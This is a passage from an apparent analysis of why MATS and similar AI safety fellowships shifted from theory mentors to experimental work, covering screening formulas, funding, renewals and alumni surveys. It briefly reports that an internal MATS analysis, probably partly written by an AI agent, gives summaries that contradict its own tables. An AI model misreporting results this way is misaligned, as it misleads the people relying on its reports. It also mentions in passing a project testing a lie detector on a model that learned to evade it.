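| Summer 2023 | about 88% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | about 50% |
| Winter 2026 | 27% |

The figures for the middle three rounds come from dividing mentors by applicants, so they're a bit rough. But MATS clearly went from having too few mentors to having several times as many as it could use. In 2022 it could say that mentor time was its limiting constraint. By 2025 the program was short of places and money overall, even if particular kinds of mentor were still scarce. A general shortage of mentors could have held theory back in the early rounds but not in the later ones, when the only shortage that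 could have mattered was of theorists who wanted to mentor and could get through selection.

MATS named 12 mentors when it advertised the winter 2026 round, including the experimenters Sam Bowman, Nicholas Carlini, Nanda and Perez. Only Ngo works mainly by conceptual argument, and nobody on the list is mainly known for proving theorems. An advertisement features the names most likely to attract applicants, so the list shows which researchers MATS expected newcomers to want to work with, not the proportion of each kind among all its mentors.

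### Kidd and Habryka on whether this was good

Kidd gave the 27 percent figure in a forum argument in late 2025. The argument was about a claim that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, and a broader complaint that MATS was attracting people who were good at getting into prestigious programs. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka knew the program well because MATS had rented Lightcone's campus for its winter 2023–24 round.

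Kidd thought critics were noticing "an increasing pivot from more theoretical to empirical AI safety mentors and research agendas", not a drop in quality. Fellows' technical ability had risen by every measure MATS had. A smaller share seemed like strong Connectors, the people who start new agendas, but he thought their number had generally risen because the program had grown and MATS considered diversity when choosing mentors. He was willing to bet that the average fellow spent much more time on machine-learning experiments, and less on reading about AI safety strategy, than three years earlier.

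He welcomed this. MATS had repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few fellows took much interest. Mentors increasingly wanted people who could do research, and most of the technical mentors Habryka respected seemed to agree that fellows could learn strategy and research taste on the job. MATS had also said earlier that it favored empirical work because projects that frequently "touch reality" often had the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk.

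Habryka answered that rising mentor ratings were what he would expect if MATS had simply added more mentors who wanted machine-learning skill and then found fellows who had it. The organizations trying to hire machine-learning researchers had the most money and offered some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs in the world. He also considered them mainly responsible for the danger. A program that supplied their hires would face huge pressure to produce what he called "line-worker talent", even if the field badly needed people who could lead. He agreed that people could often learn research taste at work, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk.

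Kidd agreed that Habryka's reading of the mentor ratings was basically correct and called the change "a feature, not a bug". He also thought automation might partly reverse it, because mentors would value strategic knowledge more and Connectors' theoretical ideas would become easier to test. Habryka doubted that categories such as Iterator and Connector captured much of importance.

They agreed about what had happened but disagreed about why and whether it was good. Habryka was mainly asking for strategic judgment and leadership, not more theorems. His argument supports theory only indirectly, because someone can be excellent at proving theorems about agents without knowing how to run an organization.

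Some evidence supports his view about money. In winter 2022–23, only two of the 17 MATS mentors, Krakovna and Ngo, worked at frontier labs, and neither was mainly an experimenter. Of the 24 mentors MATS listed in May 2024, including two in governance, six worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. At least half of the 12 it named for winter 2026 worked at frontier labs. MATS also advertises that more than 200 alumni work at a list of organizations that begins with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If MATS is judged by where its fellows end up, it has a reason to choose mentors who can get them hired.

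But most mentors in 2024 worked at nonprofits, startups and universities, and they were mostly experimenters too. Philanthropic funders also influenced the choice of mentors in 2023. And some mentors, like Turner, changed their own methods, perhaps because better models had made new experiments possible. Employers' money probably strengthened the shift, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

One applicant in the discussion had no PhD, coding skills or background in AI, and had wanted to spend the program thinking and writing about intelligence until they found a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want help testing very specific hypotheses, and the applicant had great difficulty finding one who would allow anything else.

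### Other general fellowships

AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, depends less on senior mentors than MATS does. Project leads propose topics and recruit small teams of volunteers, who mostly work part-time and online. A little-known theorist can run a project without persuading a panel of experimenters to accept them as a mentor, though the volunteers may get less expert supervision. The camp has regularly included conceptual and mathematical projects as well as experiments.

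Interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley work under its researchers, many of whom are PhD students or postdocs in machine learning. The mix of projects therefore depends largely on who is in CHAI's academic group. One MATS mentor expected to take two or three CHAI interns in summer 2024, and said they might have taken only one or two if they hadn't mentored at MATS.

SPAR, a remote part-time program, accepted about 300 people in one 2025 round, roughly three times as many as MATS. It is cheaper to expand because it doesn't pay stipends or provide housing. Kidd was confident that its average participant had much less impact than the average MATS fellow, but he suggested a long-term comparison of the programs because they differed in so many other ways.

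The Astra Fellowship competed more directly with MATS. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran it at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 round, paid the same rate, and recruited from some of the same people. One MATS fellow would otherwise have applied to Astra, and some mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another program. Experienced mentors could therefore choose between programs, and a new fellowship didn't necessarily increase the total supervision available. Among the mentors who answered a MATS survey that winter, 95 percent said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

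## How fellowship applicants are screened for coding and mathematics

In 2022, people got into MATS by answering a particular mentor's questions. Some were hard, and for that winter's round the program suggested that one strong application might be worth more than moderate ones to several mentors. One applicant to the stream run by Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar wrote a long answer, which required no working code, about how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. It proposed simulating the physics of the universe for every possible AI design, then building the design that produced the most diamond.

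Four years later, a language model graded more than a thousand applications before any mentor saw them. For experimental projects, machine-learning engineering counted two and a half times as much as mathematics.

### From mentors' questions to a coding test

Mentor-written questions suited theorists because a mentor looking for the ability to reason about idealized agents could test for it. The questions were also meant to be a strict filter. SERI MATS was more willing to reject a strong applicant than to admit a weak one, because mentors had so little time.

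Many mentors still set challenging questions in late 2023, according to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*. The next summer, a few mentors also asked some applicants to complete a timed programming exercise or submit a score from CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. One applicant sent MATS the CodeSignal score from a recent application to Anthropic.

MATS used CodeSignal scores in its own review for the three rounds from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. It had scores for 57 percent of completed applications in the first round and 71 percent in the last.

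The likely reason is the number of applicants. MATS accepted about a third of them in summer 2022 but only 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Completed applications then rose from 1,296 for winter 2026 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. A coding test gives every applicant a comparable score without using a mentor's time. There is probably no similar test of whether someone can choose a good mathematical definition.

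### An unsigned analysis from inside MATS

Most of what is known about the effects of this screening comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated May 10, 2026. The analyses list no author or publisher, but they almost certainly came from MATS staff or someone working for them, because they use application records, mentors' private ratings of fellows and an alumni survey, and recommend changes to MATS's next round.

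An AI agent probably wrote much of the text. The notes mention "project memory", and MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refers to CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding agent.

The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables. For example, it describes a modest fall in the share of applicants with doctorates, but the table shows that the share rose from 20 to 28 percent over four rounds, then dropped to 8 percent. The tables are probably more reliable because they come more directly from the calculations, but they don't always agree with each other. One gives 804 applicants at the final stage of summer 2026, while MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059.

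### The coding test predicted admission but not performance

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' coding scores with whether they were admitted and how highly their mentors later rated them. For admission, it uses the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. This probability would be 0.5 if coding scores did not help predict admission.

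| Round | Applicants with scores | Predicting admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Test scores predicted fairly well who would get in, but fellows with higher scores didn't get better ratings. The ratings covered knowledge of the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS describes the correlations between test scores and the separate ratings as small and inconsistent, but the correlation with commitment to the mission was negative in all three rounds, reaching −0.33 in summer 2025.

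Coding ability may still be useful in a fellowship. Only people who got in received ratings, and most of them were probably decent programmers. A mentor who accepts a weak programmer usually has a good reason, such as an outstanding research record, which may help that fellow do as well as the strong programmers. This would hide a real benefit of coding skill, or even make the correlation negative. The data also can't show how mathematicians with poor coding scores would have done, because few of them would have been admitted.

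Nothing else in the applications predicted the ratings very well. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the application data together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in the three rounds. The commentary's figure of less than 25 percent for every round is wrong for two of them.

MATS recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but one result is evidence against doing so. In summer 2026, MATS let 14 applicants who had missed the normal cutoff through to mentors because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Mentors wanted five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through normally. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes from this comparison that letting the high coding scorers through clearly added value.

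But that comparison group's central scores averaged 0.06 out of 4, far below the 1.78 average among people MATS had rejected, probably because its members had come in through another track or their scores were missing. Mentors wanted 19 percent of all empirical applicants at that stage, so five out of 14 still looks good, but the sample is tiny.

### Central scoring in summer 2026

Before summer 2026, the streams did most of the reviewing. That summer, MATS introduced a central review. Applicants first chose one or more broad tracks, such as Empirical or Theory, and a language model rejected those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. A language model then graded the remaining applicants' materials. Those who passed applied to particular streams. According to *Applying to MATS*, this stage could also include coding tests, work tests or interviews. Finally, each stream ranked the applicants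 it wanted.

For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one score:

Score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance was 1.0 if an applicant's research experience directly matched the streams they were interested in, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Mathematics made up 7 percent of the total (0.35 × 0.20), machine-learning engineering 17.5 percent and software engineering 10.5 percent, so the two kinds of programming together counted four times as much as mathematics. According to its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose these weights by judgment.

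Two hypothetical applicants are graded from 1 to 5. One is a mathematician who has done excellent research in a distant field but can barely train a neural network. The other is an engineer who has done fairly good research on the right subject and is excellent at machine-learning engineering.

| | Mathematician | Engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research skills | 5 | 3.5 |
| Relevance | 0.60 (distant) | 1.0 (direct) |
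| Machine-learning engineering | 1 | 5 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 2 |
| Soft skills | 4 | 4 |
| **Score with MATS's formula** | **2.84** | **3.79** |
| **Score with weights fitted to mentors' choices** | **3.37** | **3.25** |

The relevance adjustment lowers the mathematician's research grade from 5 to 3. The mathematician's technical execution grade is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.1, and the total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.35 × 2.1 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.84. The engineer's research grade stays at 3.5 and the technical execution grade is 4.1, for a total of 3.79.

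The relevance adjustment lowers the mathematician's score more than the low weight on mathematics does. It takes off a full point, slightly more than the gap between the two applicants. With adjacent experience, the mathematician would score 3.46 and still lose, while with directly relevant experience they would score 3.84 and narrowly win. The formula therefore put applicants at a disadvantage for having done their research in pure mathematics, or in any other field far from the mentors' own, and not particularly for being good at mathematics.

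### Weights that match mentors' choices

MATS also calculated which weights would best predict whether at least one stream ranked an applicant. The fitted weights were 0.571 for research skills after the relevance adjustment, 0.234 for mathematics, 0.148 for software engineering, 0.047 for soft skills and zero for machine-learning engineering. With these weights, the mathematician scores 3.37 and the engineer 3.25.

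The reversal also holds on the 0-to-4 scale that MATS actually used. Subtracting one from each grade to convert from the 1-to-5 scale gives the mathematician 2.04 and the engineer 2.79 with MATS's formula, but 2.60 and 2.25 with the fitted weights. Empirical applicants who reached the final stage averaged 2.46, so under MATS's formula the mathematician might never have reached a mentor.

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* says in its summary of these results that the fitted coefficient for mathematics was smaller than the formula's split would suggest, but its table shows a coefficient more than three times as large as the split would suggest. Anyone who read only the summary would get the opposite impression of how mentors treated mathematicians.

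Still, the fitted weights shouldn't be taken too literally, because they come from 480 applicants who had already reached the final stage, mostly by doing well on the original formula. Applicants with poor engineering grades could usually get that far only if they were unusually good at something else, so engineering would look less useful among these finalists than among all applicants. The zero for machine-learning engineering was a small negative number that MATS rounded up, and it's hard to believe that being better at training models made mentors of experimental projects less interested in someone.

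The grades were also correlated with each other. Someone good at machine-learning engineering is often good at software engineering too, so it is hard to tell which skill mentors cared about. Only 65 of the 480 applicants in the calculation were ranked by a stream. Streams ranked 147 empirical applicants that summer, so the calculation left out more than half of them, apparently because many had no relevance-adjusted research grade.

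The fitted weights predicted mentors' choices only slightly better than the original formula. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the original formula scored 0.67 (95 percent confidence interval 0.60–0.74) and the fitted weights scored 0.71 (0.64–0.78). Giving all five grades equal weight did as well as the original formula. The exact weights probably made little difference for most applicants, because most were either fairly good or fairly bad at everything. The weights matter much more for an applicant who is excellent at mathematics but has never trained a model.

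The relevance adjustment did better when tested. MATS tried other values, as high as 0.70 for distant experience, and none improved predictions by more than 0.01. An applicant whom 12 mentors interviewed in 2024 had similarly concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience. The relevance adjustment, which is the invented mathematician's biggest penalty, is therefore also the one best supported by mentors' behavior.

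### Which experimenters wanted mathematicians

Mentors' interest in mathematics varied a lot with their research area. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* repeats the calculation for three groups of empirical streams. The figures below show how strongly each grade was associated with being ranked, with the other grades held constant. Zero means no association.

| Streams | Research × relevance | Machine-learning engineering | Software | Mathematics | Soft skills |
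| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

Mathematics was the strongest predictor for interpretability streams and made little difference in the other two groups. Its weight for control and oversight streams is described as "strongly negative" in the commentary but is a small positive number in the table. Machine-learning engineering had a positive association in all three groups, which is another reason to doubt its overall weight of zero.

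This suggests that mathematicians could do well in the empirical track by applying to study how neural networks work internally, though that work is experimental. This route may also help explain where some of the mathematicians who might have become theorists went, but MATS's data don't include what applicants would have preferred to do.

The stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI used a five-hour engineering exercise to choose fellows. Of the 87 applicants who completed it, six got offers. MATS's central score had essentially no correlation with their results (+0.05), according to MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. The mathematics grade had a correlation of −0.17, which could easily be chance. But when MATS split the applicants at the median result, the higher scorers tended to have lower mathematics grades, and the confidence interval excluded a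 chance result. All 87 had passed several earlier filters, so this is weak evidence about mathematicians in general, though it fits the labs' preference for engineers in their other hiring.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, ran a selection process separate from MATS's. Of his 23 trainees who also went through the MATS process, 14 failed its central stage, but eight of those 14 still ended up on a stream's list, mostly through Nanda's process. A mentor with enough standing and time could override the central score, and in principle a theorist could have done the same.

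MATS found that, among types of references, those from AI safety organizations were most strongly associated with selection. Few mathematicians would have had a reference from one of these organizations.

### How many theory applicants got through

The formula above was for the empirical track, so a mathematician could avoid it by applying only to the Theory track. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for each track in summer 2026. "Ranked" means at least one stream put the applicant on its list.

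| Track chosen | Applied | Passed first screen | Reached final stage | Ranked | Offered a place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| **All applicants** | **2,203** | **1,991** | **804** | **189** | **126** |

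Almost a third of applicants chose Theory, so there was no general lack of interest in it. The commentary says that Theory applicants got through most stages at higher rates than others, but compared with Empirical applicants this was true at only one stage. Streams ranked 33 percent of the Theory applicants who reached them, against 23 percent of Empirical applicants. (Another of MATS's tables puts 791 Empirical applicants at that stage, which would lower their rate to 19 percent.)

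About 73 percent of ranked Empirical applicants got an offer, compared with 48 percent of ranked Theory applicants. The other 39 ranked Theory applicants went on the waiting list, which had 63 people. Theory applicants therefore made up 62 percent of the waiting list, though they were 31 percent of all applicants.

The numbers are roughly what you'd expect if theory mentors were finding more good applicants than they had room for. They are much harder to explain if theory streams were struggling to fill their places. But there are two problems with treating them as proof of a shortage.

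Applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked, and MATS counted them in each one, so the offers in the table add up to 186 even though only 126 people received one. Since 107 of those 126 had chosen Empirical, at most 19 had chosen Theory without it. At least 17 of the 36 successful Theory applicants had therefore chosen both tracks, and any of them might have received their offer from an empirical stream. At least 16 people on the waiting list had also chosen both. Some of these could have been engineers who chose Theory because it took almost no effort, then narrowly missed a place in an empirical stream.

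The other problem is that a long list of acceptable applicants doesn't necessarily mean the mentor wanted to supervise all of them. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people, with a median of seven. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, and Richard Ngo each ranked 13, and only one stream had a longer list. Demski and Ngo may have seen many promising people, or they may have named more backups than other mentors.

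ARC ranked six people and tended to place those with higher MATS central scores lower. For Ngo, the mathematics grade was a better guide than the overall score. These samples are tiny. The overall score was also designed for experimenters, so it would be surprising if it had worked well for theorists.

The summer 2026 data are moderate evidence that there were too few theory places for the applicants mentors considered acceptable. The evidence would be much stronger if MATS had published how many fellows each theory mentor could take and how many people on the waiting list had been ranked only by theory streams. The data also cover only one round, several years after theorists became a minority of MATS mentors, so they can't show that a lack of places caused the original decline.

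### Separate rules for theorists

MATS has since made its screening differ more between tracks. For the winter 2027 round, it gave empirical applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical implementation. Despite its earlier findings, it kept a coding assessment, which took three to five hours. Theory applicants who passed the first stage applied directly to streams. All applicants took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which shouldn't be hard for a mathematician.

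This returns more of the decision about theorists to theory mentors. ARC asked applicants to its autumn 2026 stream for a strong mathematical background and mathematical maturity, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Written questions are still a large part of the process. One applicant for that round answered 14 questions for nine streams, in about 4,500 words, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The applicant spent much of the time thinking through research proposals, which probably took longer for people with less background in AI safety.

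## How short projects and renewals reward visible results

A mathematician who gets into a theory stream at MATS has 10 to 12 weeks in the main program to show what they can do before applying for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows first complete two milestones, which in the past were a research plan and a poster. According to *Applying to MATS*, extension decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. These decisions matter a lot because extensions account for about 60 percent of all the time fellows spend at MATS. For autumn 2026, MATS also offered extended fellows $7,680 a month, compared with $5,000 in the main program.

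This process leaves some room for theorists. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the extension is for fellows who show strong research potential, which someone can do without a finished result. But apart from the mentor, the people judging that potential see only a plan and a poster.

### What a fellow can show after ten weeks

Suppose one fellow is testing whether a lie detector still works on a language model that has learned to evade it. By week eight, the fellow has a graph showing that the detector catches far fewer lies. If it had kept working, that would have been a result too. Another fellow is trying to define what it means for an agent to trust its successor, and by week eight has tried three definitions and found a counterexample to each. The theorist may have learned more than the experimenter, but a reviewer would have to know the literature to tell whether those three failures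 were interesting or obvious.

Some theorists can finish something in ten weeks, for example by proving a small theorem within an existing framework. People attempting new theory may need the whole program to work out what to prove.

Ten weeks is also short for experimenters. MATS surveyed and interviewed fellows who continued from its winter 2023–24 round into a four-month extension. They generally felt that when the main program ended, they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could easily judge. About 75 percent of these fellows eventually published something, counting blog posts and code, and roughly half had a peer-reviewed paper.

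To get that extension, fellows needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy. So funders were choosing between fellows before most had much to show. At that point, a preliminary graph probably helped an experimenter a lot.

Conference deadlines then shaped the extension. Papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, were due about seven weeks after the extension began, and papers for an interpretability workshop were due a week later. MATS concluded that many fellows would benefit from planning their projects around such dates. This advice suits people running experiments but is less useful to people in agent foundations, where much of the literature consists of forum posts.

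Neel Nanda judged newcomers on visible work even earlier. Rocket and colleagues describe how, in winter 2023–24, his prospective fellows took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and their performance helped determine who continued to the main research phase. A short trial like this works for interpretability because a newcomer can run a small experiment on a public model in a few days.

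### Alice and Bob

John Wentworth, who mentored at MATS in several early rounds, thinks this kind of selection has shaped the whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where he can see. He thinks most researchers work on problems where progress is easy instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

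In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Each joins a program like MATS or gets a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to report what it knows). After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the right answer. He gets small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

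Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on anything that matters much. But Bob's output is easy to see, while its effect on humanity's chances is very hard to measure. When the same thing happens to many people, most of the field ends up doing easy work, whether or not it is valuable. This can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. Alice is right that she has no traction, and if she had stayed, funders might have noticed that she had no results and stopped paying her.

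Wentworth thinks people also select themselves out much earlier. A third researcher, Carol, starts on Alice's problem and realizes that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Longer grants wouldn't help Carol much, because she gives up before any funder could reject her.

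His argument is about hard and easy problems, which is a different distinction from theory and experiment. He says that non-theorists also make progress on hard problems, and a mathematician could do Bob's job by proving theorems about debate. The model predicts a shift toward experiments only if we also assume that new theory usually takes longer to produce something visible, which seems likely.

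### A gap that repeats

Even a moderate disadvantage can have a large effect if it applies at every renewal. Suppose 100 experimenters and 100 theorists finish a fellowship, then face three decisions: an extension, a first grant, and a second grant or job. Each time, funders and employers keep 80 percent of the remaining experimenters and 50 percent of the remaining theorists (both rates are invented).

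| Stage | Experimenters | Theorists | Theorists' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After the first decision | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| After the second | 64 | 25 | 28% |
| After the third | 51 | 13 | 20% |

The result depends most on the assumption that the gap in renewal rates stays the same at every decision. Each decision multiplies the ratio of experimenters to theorists by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so three decisions multiply it by 1.6³, or about 4.1. If theorists were at a disadvantage only in the first decision, they would make up 38 percent at the end. If the renewal rates were 80 percent for experimenters and 70 percent for theorists at all three decisions, theorists would make up 40 percent.

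In practice the gap might shrink, because theorists who get through the first decision have a record and at least one funder who understands their work. It might also grow if funders lose patience. The arithmetic would be the same if the gap arose because theorists were doing worse research or, like Alice, choosing to leave.

An even intake is also unrealistic for recent years. Only 8 percent of MATS fellows worked on agent foundations in winter 2023–24, before anyone decided on their extensions. Renewals could have made the most difference around 2022, when about half of MATS's mentors were theorists.

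### Whether funders are right to want visible progress

A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that much of what Wentworth criticized was people correctly choosing problems they could make progress on. If Alice makes no progress in several months and Bob makes some, that's some evidence that the next newcomer should join Bob. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, though he doesn't think they are. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a theorist who helped organize a conference that Wentworth praised, called research on debate vitally important.

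But a few months without results is weak evidence against a theoretical project. A commenter pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory. Another replied that examples like this reflect survivorship bias, since plenty of obsessed people may have spent ten years on something that didn't work. If good theory can look like failure for years, a funder who insists on early results will reject some of the best theorists, and one who doesn't will pay for a lot of work that never succeeds.

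Evaluations and demonstrations made up about a third of the research in MATS's summer 2023 round, and interpretability about a fifth. Participants in a discussion of the round tried to guess how much the pressure for measurable results had affected these shares. One guessed, without much confidence, that they would have been at most half as large without that pressure. Another thought the actual shares were reasonable given how valuable the work was.

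### Ngo's fellows who were happy to think

Richard Ngo described the same pressure in a forum discussion in late 2025. He wrote that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from "legible projects", which other people can easily understand and evaluate. Most projects at a recent MATS poster session had seemed fairly shallow to him, though he acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months.

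For his latest group, Ngo chose people who seemed likely to be happy thinking for the whole program without feeling much internal pressure to produce something. He based this partly on his own experience. In a 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans, he had mostly sat around and thought about AI safety for three months. He came away with some blog posts but no particularly legible results, and he believed the internship had helped him think more deeply later.

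He didn't yet know how well his new approach would work. The approach probably makes the three months more useful for theory, but it can't change what employers and funders look for afterward. It may also favor people who have less need to worry about their next job.

### Whether student clubs recruited the wrong people

Wentworth blames much of the problem on recruiting. He believes most newcomers in recent years came through university clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These clubs attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks these students don't know enough to see where to start on the hardest problems, so he would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

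He later explained that he was thinking mainly of physicists' knowledge of applied mathematics, and less of their raw intelligence. People usually start on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something in another field and borrowing the tools that work there, so someone who has studied more fields has more tools to try.

A reply from MATS's side disputed the claim about clubs. Undergraduates made up only about 20 percent of fellows in the previous four or so programs, and roughly half of fellows were working professionals. Applicants most often came through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and, in sixth place, student groups.

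This is good evidence that MATS wasn't mostly training undergraduates. It is weaker evidence about the clubs, since someone could have discovered alignment through a club and heard about MATS from a friend years later. It also doesn't show that fellows had the mathematics Wentworth wanted. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, the highest qualification was a master's degree for 40 percent of respondents and a PhD for 20 percent. Wentworth would not be satisfied by most of those PhDs, because he thinks a physics doctorate gives people much more general technical skill than one in machine learning or almost any other technical field.

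### What alumni reported

The 2024 survey covers the period when MATS still had many theorists as mentors. Of the 72 respondents, 49 percent were working or interning in alignment and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post. A theorist can realistically write a forum post, so having to publish was probably less of an obstacle in those years than having to produce conference papers would have been.

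When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them in hiring, 49 percent mentioned research or technical skills and 38 percent mentioned career capital that employers could easily recognize. A few answers fit Wentworth's model quite well. One person had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker, more tractable ones. Another had found working on short-term grants too stressful. A third said that without MATS they would probably have spent more time learning to code, which wouldn't have helped at the Alignment Research Center but might have been useful later.

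Other answers don't fit as well. One alumnus was trying to break neural networks into understandable parts because they thought this would eventually make it possible to start agent foundations research properly. An outsider might still think they had given up on theory for easier work.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It broke down 106 of these by the last part of the program the respondent had attended, so people who had an extension can be compared with people who didn't. The figures below combine the rounds from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25.

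| Outcome since MATS | Main program only (27 people) | Extension as well (36 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any publication | 74% | 81% |
| Paper at a top conference | 41% | 42% |
| Received funding | 48% | 56% |

If missing an extension usually ended people's research careers, the first group should have done much worse. The differences are small, and with so few people they could easily be due to chance. But alumni chose whether to respond, and those who left the field after failing to get an extension were probably the least likely to answer, so the survey tends to miss people like Alice. Some of the first group may also have turned down an extension because they already had a job.

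The employment figures from this survey are hard to believe. They imply that about 95 percent of the 106 alumni worked at AI safety organizations and 81 percent at frontier labs, while MATS's commentary puts the share at safety organizations at 50 to 80 percent or more. The figures probably reflect an error in coding the answers.

When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 named professional connections, and 21 named a reference from their mentor, which many employers rely on. Skill was the most common single answer, so the commentary's description of it as less important than connections and credentials is true only if you add the other answers together. Alumni apparently valued both what they had learned and the evidence they could show to other people.

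Neither survey separates theorists from experimenters. Comparing the two groups would be the most direct test of the selection model, and MATS could probably do it by matching responses to mentors. The comparison would need to include more than papers, since publication is a narrow measure of impact, as MATS acknowledges in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*.

### How many fellows get extensions

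In the 2025 discussion, a commenter suggested that fellows had little time to read about AI safety strategy because they were competing for extension funding. Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 75 percent of all fellows in its last program into the six-month extension, so the pressure might not be that great anymore.

Extensions have become easier to get. After the winter 2023–24 round, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for one (72 percent), or about 57 percent of the round's 63 fellows. By May 2026, MATS was advertising that over 80 percent of fellows received an extension. At these rates, a typical fellow doesn't need a spectacular result after three months to get one.

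But the overall rate could be high even if the rate for theorists were much lower, because there are so few of them. If theorists were 10 percent of a round and half of them got extensions, 78 percent of the other fellows would need to get one for the overall rate to be 75 percent. These rates are almost the same as those in the invented example. MATS hasn't published extension rates by track, so outsiders can't tell whether such a gap exists.

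Researchers also need new funding or a job when an extension ends. About five months after the 2024 extension, three of the 18 people who responded to MATS's follow-up had no paid position. One-third of respondents were doing independent research, and most of those who had considered that option earlier were worried about its stability. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did so. Most of those surveyed near the end of the extension worried about technical readiness, including top labs' requirements for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering experience. A theorist with the same worry would have had a good reason to spend the extension learning to run experiments.

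In August 2026, MATS launched a much longer program, a residency that lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. It is meant for ambitious projects that need years of sustained work, and residents can take risks without fearing an unconventional outcome. This could suit theorists well, although MATS still expects each resident to leave with a substantial body of work that others can review. Applicants also need a serious body of work already, so most new theorists would have to complete several short projects before applying.

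## Fellowships and jobs for mathematicians, and who filled them

Since 2022, several small programs have recruited people who already had years of mathematical or scientific training and taught them about AI risk. Their shortages varied. One had strong applicants but little money and only one mentor, while another accepted 40 percent of its first applicants and then expanded quickly.

### PIBBSS and researchers from other fields

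The PIBBSS fellowship brings in PhD students, postdocs and people with similar experience from fields such as mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy to work on AI safety for about three months. The initials stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, but the organization has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence.

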